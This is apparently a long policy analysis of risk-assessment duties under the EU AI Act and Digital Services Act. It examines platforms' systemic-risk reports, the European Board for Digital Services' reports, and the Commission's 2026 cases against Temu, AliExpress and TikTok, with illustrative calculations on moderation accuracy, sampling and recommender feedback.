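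The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it by 16 months, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards for providers and in national arrangements for supervision. These delays are a weaker reason for postponing Article 27 than for postponing the rules on product design, since a housing office can describe its own procedures and applicants without a technical standard, although it still needs information from the provider and an authority to notify.

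### Evidence from use

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*, the Council started a HUDERIA Academy and Platform in June 2025 to put the method into practice. The 2026 edition of HUDERIA contains many illustrative examples but reports no pilots. The first compulsory assessments under Article 27 are a year away, so any that deployers have completed so far are voluntary.

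Irigoyen and colleagues found that methods for assessing AI risk have often not been tested across different kinds of organisation. A pilot of either instrument would be most informative if it continued after the system was in use. The housing office, for example, could compare the harms it predicted with a year of complaints and successful appeals, and contact a sample of rejected applicants who had neither complained nor appealed.

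## The EU Digital Services Act: the duty and the platforms' reports

Article 27 of the AI Act does not yet apply, but the largest online services in the EU have had to assess their risks every year since 2023. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires this of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for the year to February 2026. These services included social networks, shops, app stores, pornography sites, Google Maps and Wikipedia.

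### Four groups of systemic risk

Article 34 requires providers to assess any systemic risk that stems from the design or functioning of a service, or from the way people use it. The Act does not define "systemic risk", but it lists four groups of risk that every assessment must cover. The examples below come from the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose) in the Council of the EU's text of the Act.

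| Group | What the assessment must cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Its spread through the service | Child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, dangerous or counterfeit goods |
| Fundamental rights | Actual or foreseeable harm to rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination | Abusive complaints that silence a speaker, interfaces that exploit children's inexperience |
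| Civic life | Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security | Bots and fake accounts that spread disinformation |
| Health and safety | Gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being | False health information, designs that encourage addiction |

The groups overlap. A fake sexual video of a woman running for parliament could be illegal, invade her privacy, affect the election and count as gender-based violence. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who sums up the list as "everything we cherish". A company can hardly argue that a serious problem falls outside such a list, but it has to decide for itself which problems deserve the most attention.

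The assessment must be specific to the service, so a company that runs a video site and an app store cannot use the same one for both. It must also consider the severity and probability of the risks. For severity, the recitals suggest asking how many people an effect could reach, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These questions closely resemble scope and reversibility in HUDERIA.

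### Design, manipulation and language

Providers have to examine how five parts of their own business influence the risks:

- recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and other relevant algorithms
- content moderation
- terms and conditions, and how the company enforces them
- the selection and display of advertisements
- practices for collecting and using data

A video about extreme dieting may do little damage on a page few people visit, but much more if a recommender system shows similar videos to the same teenager every night. An assessor who judged only the video would miss this difference. The recitals also state that providers should consider lawful content that contributes to a risk, such as misleading claims, and that companies generally design their services to benefit their business models, which often depend on advertising. The Act therefore recognises commercial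 incentives, unlike HUDERIA's list of questions.

Providers must also analyse intentional manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts, and the rapid spread of illegal content. The assessment has to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those of a single member state. Apple's 2025 assessment of its App Store mentions the risk that a gambling app may be lawful in one country and illegal in another. Sellers can also use slang to hide a drug sale from a moderation system.

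A company must assess the risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The Act does not define a critical impact, and the company makes the first judgement. If it wrongly decides that a feature is minor, the feature may reach millions of people before anyone assesses it.

### Eleven kinds of mitigation

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to the risks the company has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure as examples. Some change parts of the product, such as its interface, algorithms or advertising. Others change the terms of use, the speed and staffing of moderation, or the company's internal testing and supervision. The list also includes age checks and parental controls, clear labels on deepfakes, information for users, and cooperation with other platforms or with "trusted flaggers",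 organisations that regulators have approved to report illegal content.

A mitigation can itself do harm. For example, a stricter filter for terrorist videos may also delete a journalist's footage of an attack. Article 35 therefore requires providers to pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights, and the recitals highlight freedom of expression. Under the recitals, a measure should also be proportionate to the company's economic capacity, so the richest companies have little justification for choosing an ineffective measure because it costs less.

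### Auditors, publication and researchers

Each provider must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance at least once a year. The firm cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related non-audit services in the previous twelve months. The provider must give the firm access to its data and premises. The firm gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. If the opinion is negative or comes with comments, the provider has a month to explain how it will follow the firm's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

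Providers also have to publish their assessments and audits, including any assessment they made before launching a new feature. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish them, so the public may not see the data behind a company's conclusions.

Article 40 partly fills this gap. Researchers can request access to a company's internal data through the national regulator in the country where the company is established. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. If the company doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, it can ask the regulator to amend the request, but it must propose an alternative. A separate rule gives researchers access to data that is already public on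 the service.

In practice, access to platforms' data has been difficult. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organisation based in The Hague, reports that platforms obstruct or refuse requests and that few civil society organisations have the expertise to analyse internal data. X, formerly Twitter, was fined €120 million, partly for failures in researcher access.

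The Commission has the final say on whether an assessment is adequate, and has opened cases against Temu and TikTok, among others. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Three commitments in EU law

Correia de Carvalho (2025) argues in *It will be what we want it to be* that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together commit the EU to a view of risk in which assessors should treat systemic risks as sociotechnical, use methods that suit the context, and involve civil society in finding and reducing the risks.

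Articles 34 and 35 support the first commitment well, although they never use the word "sociotechnical". They cover a service's design, the way people use it, its terms of use, its moderation staff and deliberate manipulation. They also firmly support the second commitment by requiring assessments that are specific to the service, take account of regions and languages, and take place before critical new features are introduced.

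Support for civil society involvement is weaker. Recital 90 says providers should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted" by the risks and by the measures they take. It suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables, and says providers should involve users, affected groups and independent experts "where appropriate". Article 34 doesn't mention consultation. Neither specifies which groups a provider must consult, when it must consult them, or whether it must respond to them.

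The Commission's rules for auditors help a little, because they require auditors to describe how the company tested its assumptions with affected groups (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025, *Doing Audits Right?*). Civil society can also contribute to codes of conduct and, if it meets the conditions, request data. Correia de Carvalho still finds the mechanisms for participation "especially unclear". A company could plausibly say that it had followed the recital if it held one round table and ignored everything it heard.

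### Ratings that are hard to compare

Platforms first published their assessments in November 2024. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) compared how social media companies rated their risks in the 2024 reports. Most rated a risk both before mitigation (inherent risk) and after it (residual risk), but their methods otherwise differed. X and TikTok used five levels for severity and four for probability, Snapchat used three for each, and Google used no numbered scale. TikTok considered the number of people affected, the type of harm and who would suffer it, whereas Google considered only scope and how far it could remedy the harm.

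Meta's ratings for two of its services illustrate the method. A higher tier means a higher risk.

| Risk | Facebook, before and after mitigation | Instagram, before and after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5, then 2 | 4, then 2 |
| Hate speech | 4, then 2 | 4, then 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2, then 2 | 2, then 1 |

Meta places three very different risks on Facebook in the same tier. That could be accurate if Facebook's controls on child abuse material are far stronger than its controls on copyright, but readers would need evidence about the controls to judge. Comparing companies is even harder because X numbers its tiers in the opposite direction to Meta, with critical and high residual risks in Tier 1 and low ones in Tier 3.

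The companies also differ over where risk comes from. In 2024 X described many of the harms on its service as extensions of "rapidly evolving offline risks" and warned that bad actors might stay ahead of its controls. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to those who misuse the service. Article 34 requires companies to assess what the design and use of their services add to offline problems such as hate and fraud, and an account of bad actors doesn't do that.

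### The evidence behind the ratings

ECNL focused on fundamental rights when it reviewed the assessments that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube wrote from 2023 to 2025. It found that their structure had improved, and by the third round every platform except YouTube had a section on rights. ECNL saw no comparable improvement in substance, although each report was more than 100 pages long.

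In 2025, TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium". It named five rights as the most relevant but did not rate them separately. A medium risk to privacy and a medium risk to free expression would call for different measures, and a single rating for all rights could hide a severe risk to one of them. YouTube said it had checked its list of risks against every article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but did not publish the results. On privacy, it discussed outsiders' access to personal data but neglected the effects of its own profiling and targeted advertising.

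The reports included numbers, but these often didn't support the claims made with them. For example, TikTok cited the number of posts it had removed before anyone complained as a sign that its moderation worked. Without an estimate of how much illegal content people upload, a large number could mean either efficient moderation or a serious problem with illegal content. The number also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

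X reported that users had appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels, and that it had reversed about 1% of those it reviewed on appeal. X concluded from this that the labels were roughly 99% accurate. At these rates, 10,000 labelled posts would lead to 200 appeals and two reversals. The other 9,800 labels might be right, or the people who wrote those posts might not have known how to appeal.

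ECNL uses appeals to make the opposite argument. In the first half of 2025 YouTube received 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of the decisions, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the posts whose removal users had challenged, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. ECNL is right that the companies should have discussed these figures, but a high reversal rate doesn't contradict a high accuracy rate. People appeal mostly when they feel wronged, so appealed decisions aren't representative of all decisions. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 20,000. If users appeal against 13,000 of the wrong decisions and 17,000 of the right ones, the platform will reverse 43% of the decisions it reviews and still have been 98% accurate.

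### Outside evidence, languages and countries

In their reports, the platforms list many meetings with outsiders but seldom say what they learned. Facebook named topics such as women's safety but did not report what participants said. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but not what it learned there. According to ECNL, X consulted mostly governments and law enforcement bodies. These bodies may know a lot about terrorism and fraud, but they are poorly placed to speak for people whose lawful protest a platform has removed.

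ECNL also found no response to relevant published criticism, including Amnesty's research on how TikTok's feed affects children. A platform might have good reasons to reject an outside study, but it should at least give them, because Recital 90 calls for platforms to use the best available information.

The platforms' reports covered languages mostly by giving counts of moderators. In October 2025, X reported having no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. Several platforms had none for Maltese or Irish. The reports also overlooked widely spoken languages without official EU status, such as Arabic, Turkish and Romani. Moderator counts are useful warnings, but they don't measure risk. An assessor would also want to know how often automated systems make mistakes in each language and how long users wait for someone to review a complaint.

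Coverage of countries was just as patchy. In 2023 TikTok included case studies of Spain and France but none of the other 25 member states. In 2025 it said it considered local and linguistic differences but did not say which risks were local. ECNL found no assessment that dealt systematically with the EU's diversity, and little attention to migrants or Roma communities.

ECNL chose five services that it thought most likely to affect civic life, so its results may not hold for marketplaces or app stores. It also read the published versions of the platforms' reports, but the Commission can ask for the supporting documents, which may contain better evidence.

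### Minors and generative AI in the 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the latest assessments on 1 December, while they were still being published. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment, access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. These changes suggest that specific guidance affects what companies write, though they don't show that children are safer.

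Generative AI now appears in assessments of many kinds of harm. Google added risks concerning suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, said that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. This figure has the same weakness as TikTok's count of removals, because it was unclear how many AI-generated videos had gone unlabelled.

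Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. This argument about social context is fair to raise, and Pornhub could support it with data on where visitors go after a country imposes age checks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Outside auditors are evidently willing to contradict the companies that pay them, but FTI's opinion alone did not change Pornhub's policy.

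### The Board's first report and its critics

The Board must report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. In its first report, published on 18 November 2025, it listed familiar dangers, including child abuse material, counterfeit toys and unapproved medicines, and reported concern that recommender systems promote harmful content to hold people's attention. It also warned that platforms may remove too much content, and described AI in content moderation as both a risk factor and a way to reduce risk. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, found that regulators still depended on companies to point out problems.

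Watolla criticised the Board's use of sources in April 2026. The first report describes the companies' documents in detail but gives little information on how the Board selected studies from universities and civil society. Apart from a few quotations from company reports, it does not link claims to sources. For instance, the Board might write that "several" providers had reported a risk without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether the risk concerns social networks, marketplaces or both. The report also lacks the breakdown by member state that the Act requires where applicable, and the Board did not judge whether any mitigation worked.

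Watolla seems mistaken in complaining that the Board covered only risks that had already caused harm. Watolla cites the statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which means that the Board described possible harms and left out the record of actual ones. This is still a serious omission, because a regulator needs that record to tell whether companies' forecasts are accurate.

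The second report, from July 2026, goes somewhat further. It lists supporting studies, quotes company assessments with page numbers, and describes mitigation separately for social media, marketplaces, pornography sites and search engines. It also includes risks that companies had missed if several independent experts confirmed them. The Board acknowledges that illegal content and threats to elections may differ between countries, but it organises its chapters by type of risk. It again declines to call any practice "best" or "good". *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, nevertheless described the measures in the Board's first report as "effective", which the Board had not established.

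### Political choices as company procedure

Griffin objects to the whole approach. People disagree about what healthy public debate looks like, how much offensive speech a society should tolerate, and who should own the places where public debate happens. Once the law calls these matters "risks", they look like technical problems for experts to manage. Small product changes then seem like the natural response, and people overlook larger questions about a company's power or business model. The law also lets companies define each risk first, while regulators and researchers depend on the companies' data, so Griffin expects the result to suit the companies.

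The published reports partly support this objection. They can fold a decision about which political posts millions of people will see into a "medium" rating for all fundamental rights, with no account of who benefits. But public officials also have influence. In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin recalls that Thierry Breton, then a European Commissioner, publicly pressed platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content during the war in Gaza. Civil society groups feared that this would suppress political speech.

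That episode also shows why more direct rules are not an easy solution. Griffin concedes that governments could abuse more prescriptive regulation of online media. A law specifying which political content a platform should demote would make the choice more openly political, but the government of the day might choose in its own interest. A duty to assess risks leaves more room for disagreement, although it also gives the companies some of the discretion.

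Outsiders can also use the duty to challenge companies. *The Politics of Risk* uses the accounting scholar Michael Power's distinction between harm to the public and the "secondary" risk that others will think an organisation handled that harm inadequately. A researcher who shows that a platform's filter removes lawful posts in Arabic gives the company a reason to worry about fines and publicity, even if it cares little about those posts. This tactic works better for groups with money, expertise and access to data.

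Other writers stress learning. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* calls systemic risk assessment a "virtuous loop" but acknowledges that it is "unknown territory" for industry, academics and regulators. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that outside researchers could contribute evidence despite the vague definitions, and that their main obstacles were practical.

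Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* describes a March 2025 workshop where participants wanted researchers to act as an "epistemic counterpower" that exposes gaps in what companies and regulators claim to know. They also warned against researchers becoming an extension of the regulator. Many preferred a broad definition of systemic risk because a narrow one might entrench the companies' view. Some suggested keeping the term broad for data requests but setting firmer benchmarks for company assessments. This compromise is attractive because it would make the reports easier to check without limiting what researchers can study.

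The evidence that platforms are learning is modest so far. They have added sections on rights and responded to the guidelines on children, but most still don't publish the information an outsider would need to challenge a risk rating.

### Samples that an auditor could check

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues propose that auditors test companies' claims on samples of real content. A sample from before moderation shows what people upload, and one from after moderation shows what users can still see. Lawyers or trained reviewers then judge each post against the law and the platform's terms.

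An invented platform that receives a million posts illustrates the value of comparing samples.

| | Illegal posts | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Still online | 1,000 | 988,000 |

The platform could truthfully report that it removed 11,000 posts and made the right decision 99.7% of the time. Yet 18% of its removals were wrong, and one illegal post in ten stayed up. An auditor who looked only at what was still online could estimate how much illegal content the platform had missed, but would not see the 2,000 lawful posts it had deleted. The auditor would need a sample of removed posts to find those, and outside researchers can rarely get one.

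A random sample can also be too small to show how well moderation works. A random sample of 1,000 posts from those still online would contain about one illegal post on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none. If one post in 500 were in Maltese, the sample would include about two Maltese posts. An auditor who wants to know how well moderation works for Maltese speakers therefore has to sample Maltese posts separately. The Commission's audit rules require auditors to choose their samples without interference from the company and to justify the size and method.

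Sampling works best for the first group of risks because reviewers have a specific post to judge, though they may disagree about whether it is illegal and the answer can vary between countries. A sample of posts cannot show whether a feed is addictive or has damaged an election, because those harms depend on what people see over time and how they react. Sekwenz and colleagues accept that no single method will suit every risk and platform.

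### A decision tree for fundamental rights

For the second group, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of linked questions. The assessor first confirms that the Act applies and describes the context. The assessor then divides the platform into parts, such as recommendations, moderation and advertising, and identifies the people each part affects. For each risk, the assessor records which right the platform interferes with, how it does so and whether the interference is justified. Further questions cover severity, duration, reversibility, financial loss and effects on well-being.

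The toolkit treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation. A gay politician may cope well with ordinary criticism but become vulnerable during an election campaign, when abuse spreads quickly and moderators respond slowly. An assessor using a fixed list of vulnerable groups might leave out politicians or treat all gay users as equally at risk.

The main benefit is a record that others can check. If an auditor disagrees with the result, they can find the answer that led to it and ask for evidence. TikTok would have to support its single rating for fundamental rights with separate answers for privacy, expression and each of the other rights. But a company could still give convenient answers, so the auditor would need data as well as the completed tree.

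The toolkit's developers refined it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users. This is a reasonable way to find confusing questions, but it does not show whether different assessors would reach the same result or whether a platform would discover more risks by using the tree.

### The review of the Act

ECNL wants the Commission to specify what data companies must disclose, and doubts that the reports will improve much without such guidance. The Commission could consider this request in its evaluation of the Act. On 4 December 2026, it opened a call for evidence on whether the Act has met its objectives (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). The announcement lists complaint handling, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct among the provisions to be examined. It does not mention Articles 34 and 35, but the general question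 is broad enough to include them. Anyone can respond until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

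## Temu and TikTok: what the European Commission found missing

The European Commission can fine a company over the evidence in its platform's risk report, which civil society groups such as ECNL can only criticise. It did so for the first time in May 2026, when it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu. By the end of November it had also fined AliExpress and issued three preliminary findings against TikTok and a new one against Temu.

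Only the fines are final decisions. In a preliminary finding, the Commission explains why it believes a company has broken the law. The company can then read the investigation file and reply in writing. The Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services before it decides, and the company can challenge a final decision in the EU courts.

| Date in 2026 | Company and subject | Duty at issue | Status |
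|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok, addictive design | Assess and reduce risk | Preliminary |
| 28 May | Temu, illegal products | Assess risk | Final, €200 million fine |
| 20 July | AliExpress, illegal products | Assess and reduce risk | Final, €550 million fine |
| 24 July | TikTok, minors' public accounts | Keep minors' accounts safe | Preliminary |
| 6 November | TikTok, repeated recommendations | Assess and reduce risk | Preliminary |
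| 17 November | Temu, illegal products | Reduce risk | Preliminary |

### The faults in Temu's assessment

Temu entered the EU market in 2023 and has 130 million users there, according to DW. The European Commission fined the company over its 2024 risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults in that assessment.

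Temu had relied on general information about online shopping. The Commission expected evidence about Temu's own service, including public reports and product tests. A figure for the whole industry averages over shops with different sellers, prices and checks, so applying it to a single shop is a form of the portability trap.

Temu had also seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products. It had not properly assessed how its recommender systems or the influencers who promote its products could spread illegal goods further.

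An assessor who only counts listings and ignores how the platform promotes them can underestimate how many customers receive illegal items. Suppose 1% of the listings on an invented marketplace are illegal and each customer buys 25 items a year. If customers choose among the listings at random, 22% will receive at least one illegal item in a year (1 − 0.99²⁵). Now suppose the recommender system shows each illegal item four times as often as a legal one. Illegal items then make up 3.9% of what customers see, and if purchases follow views, 63% of customers will receive at least one.

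Influencers widen the context further because they promote Temu's products on other companies' services. Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, told Jahangir for *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026) that the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34. Goanta thinks a marketplace has to understand the consequences of its business wherever they occur. This standard is demanding because Temu can see which sales an influencer brings in but may know little about the influencer's audience. But Temu pays the influencers, so it can make payment conditional on their supplying information or following rules.

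### What the mystery shoppers found

Besides Temu's documents, the Commission relied on a mystery shopping exercise, in which an independent testing organisation acting on its behalf obtained products as ordinary customers would. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

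The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. Both had also found high rates of non-compliance among Temu products in the categories tested. Consumer groups had reported similar problems. Jahangir describes tests published in February 2025 by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, which found phthalates in toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit. BEUC's complaints in May 2024 had helped prompt the investigation.

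These results don't show what share of all Temu's products are illegal, because the testers selected the chargers and customs officers tend to open parcels they already suspect. They can still set a minimum. If chargers and baby toys made up 5% of purchases and 60% of them failed, at least 3% of all purchases would be illegal, even if every other product were legal. Temu could have done the same calculation with better data, because it knows what its customers buy.

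The Commission's press release uses the terms "very high" and "high" without giving the percentages or the number of products tested, so readers cannot judge how far Temu's estimate was from the truth.

### Temu's reply and the size of the fine

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the case concerned its first assessment under the Digital Services Act and did not reflect its current systems, which it had since improved. The systems may have improved, but that does not answer the criticism of the 2024 assessment. The Commission also relied partly on an interim assessment from 2025, so its decision was not based only on Temu's first assessment.

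The objection to the size of the fine is hard to accept, because the fine was well under a tenth of the maximum. Gulf News' *Commission says Temu neglected systemic risks from illegal products in EU* gives Temu's revenue for the previous year as $61.7 billion, which would allow a fine of up to about $3.7 billion. A Commission official explained that the fine covered a risk assessment for a single year.

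A company of Temu's size could treat a €200 million fine as a cost of doing business. The order to correct the risk assessment may matter more, because the Commission can impose further periodic penalty payments if Temu does not comply.

### The action plan and the second case

Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting its assessment, and the Commission accepted one on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five measures. Temu will:

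- analyse the risks of its own platform
- use reliable metrics to check whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal content
- assess the limits of its content moderation
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods
- study deliberate manipulation, such as sellers using Temu's own features to promote illegal listings

The Commission gave Temu four months to carry out a Digital Services Act plan. The plan requires an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026).

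Most of these measures produce knowledge, but a better assessment does not take an unsafe toy off sale. On 17 November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to reduce the risk. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers.

The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not read the reports it receives. Its moderators mainly check the information in a listing and whether it follows Temu's terms, so a dangerous product can stay on sale if its description is accurate. The numbers of moderators and inspections have not grown with the number of listings.

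The penalties have a similar gap. When Temu closes one store, the trader can keep selling through others, and a trader can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends any store. A count of closed stores would therefore look like progress even if the same traders were still selling the same chargers.

Temu's handling of high-risk products shows why the law separates the duty to assess risks from the duty to reduce them. Temu had correctly classified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk, but it did not prioritise them for physical checks. A company can also make the opposite mistake by inspecting thousands of products without finding out whether they are the dangerous ones. If the Commission confirms its view, Temu could receive a second fine, and carrying out the October plan would not be a complete defence.

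The original investigation also covers addictive design, the transparency of recommendations and researchers' access to data. Consumer law has produced a faster result on addictive design. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) reports that on 26 November Temu promised to stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" before they could shop, and to stop pressuring them with messages such as "almost sold out". National authorities had objected to the practices themselves, so they did not have to show that Temu had assessed them badly.

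### The AliExpress fine

AliExpress received the larger fine because the final decision covers the duties in both Article 34 and Article 35 (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and probably also because the breach lasted longer. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that the company judged its moderation by a single figure that did not show whether illegal products reappeared. It also reports that the Commission's own tests found many illegal products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised before removing them. The company called the fine disproportionate and, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026), plans to appeal.

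### TikTok's addictive design

A laboratory can test whether a charger is safe, and the result doesn't depend on who buys it. The harms in the TikTok cases depend much more on the user and on when and how long that person uses the app. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), and the Commission has been investigating it since February 2024. All three findings described here are preliminary.

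The February finding concerns four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constant new content rewards people for scrolling and puts them into an "autopilot mode", which may reduce self-control and lead to compulsive use. The Commission is particularly concerned about minors and vulnerable adults.

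TikTok's assessment left out some obvious signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The criticism is strong because TikTok could have measured both from its own records. A teenager who averages 90 minutes a day could be watching after school or from midnight until half past one, and the second pattern is more worrying because the teenager loses sleep.

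Night use and frequent opening are only indicators of compulsive use, however. A teenager may be on the app at midnight because of insomnia, and someone else may open it often to answer friends. To distinguish these cases from compulsive use, TikTok would have to ask users whether they had wanted to stop, or test what happens when the app makes stopping easier.

The Commission also doubts the existing safeguards. Users can easily dismiss screen-time reminders, and parental controls work only if parents have the time and skill to set them up. The staff check in the clinic example had the same weakness. A parent who works nights may never open the settings, and their child may also be using the app unsupervised.

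The Commission's proposed changes would alter TikTok for everyone. TikTok could disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. The Commission based its views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, a review of research, and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction.

In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means. It did not say in the statement which parts were wrong. The most useful reply would be data on how many users stop after seeing a reminder.

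### Public accounts for minors

The July finding is narrower. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, so anyone may be able to see their videos, even without a TikTok account. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through its main feed, For You.

Here the risk comes from the design combined with a young person's choice and an audience of strangers. A 16-year-old may make a dance video for classmates, and the feed may then show it to adults in other countries. The video is harmless in itself, but it could lead to unwanted contact, or someone could copy it for another purpose.

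The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes changing who can see minors' videos by default. Even on a "public" account, only TikTok users the minor has accepted would see the videos at first. Older minors could choose a wider audience within TikTok, but nobody outside the platform should have access, and TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users.

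The Commission's summary compares these settings with its guidelines on protecting minors. It cites no study of how often public accounts lead to harm and identifies no gap in TikTok's risk assessment. This makes the case simpler to prove, because an investigator can check a default setting in a few minutes, but it leaves unclear how much minors would benefit from the changes. Some teenagers use a public account to find an audience for their music or a campaign, and they would lose part of that audience under the proposed ban on recommendations.

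### Repeated recommendations

In November the Commission said that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok's For You feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls this the "rabbit hole effect" and warns that it can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

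Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials gave the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" as examples. One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can hurt a young or vulnerable viewer.

A simplified model shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 5% of a user's videos are about dieting, and the user watches those for 30 seconds each and all others for 10. The feed then gives each topic a share of the next batch equal to its share of viewing time. If s is dieting's current share, its next share is

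s′ = 30s / (30s + 10(1 − s)) = 3s / (1 + 2s)

| Batch | Share of videos about dieting |
|---|---|
| First | 5% |
| Second | 14% |
| Third | 32% |
| Fourth | 59% |
| Fifth | 81% |

The user has never asked for these videos and may dislike them, but the model counts every extra second of viewing as interest. Suppose the user presses "not interested" after the fourth batch, which halves dieting's share to 29%. If the user still watches dieting videos for longer than others, the share rises to 55% in the next batch. TikTok's actual system uses more signals and includes a safeguard against repetition, so these figures are only an illustration. They match the Commission's complaint that the button may not change the feed enough because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the user's choice.

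The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible, because an investigator can create accounts that behave differently and compare what the feed shows each one. The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them, which also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

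### What TikTok's report said about rabbit holes

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the Commission's finding with TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which addresses the subject using the term "Concentrated Content". In the assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the platform's rules.

TikTok grouped concentrated content with extended use and social comparison in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It judged the severity medium-high, the probability likely and the remaining risk medium. The report has little information on how often similar videos follow the first one, whether they become more extreme or whether they keep people on the app for longer. Without that information, a reader cannot work out how TikTok judged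 the probability of a rabbit hole, or whether that probability differs between adults and minors.

The evidence for the safeguards has a similar flaw. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company supported its medium rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so removals do not show whether it works. Isola also objects that TikTok measured its user tools by how many people adopted them, not by what happened to their feeds afterwards.

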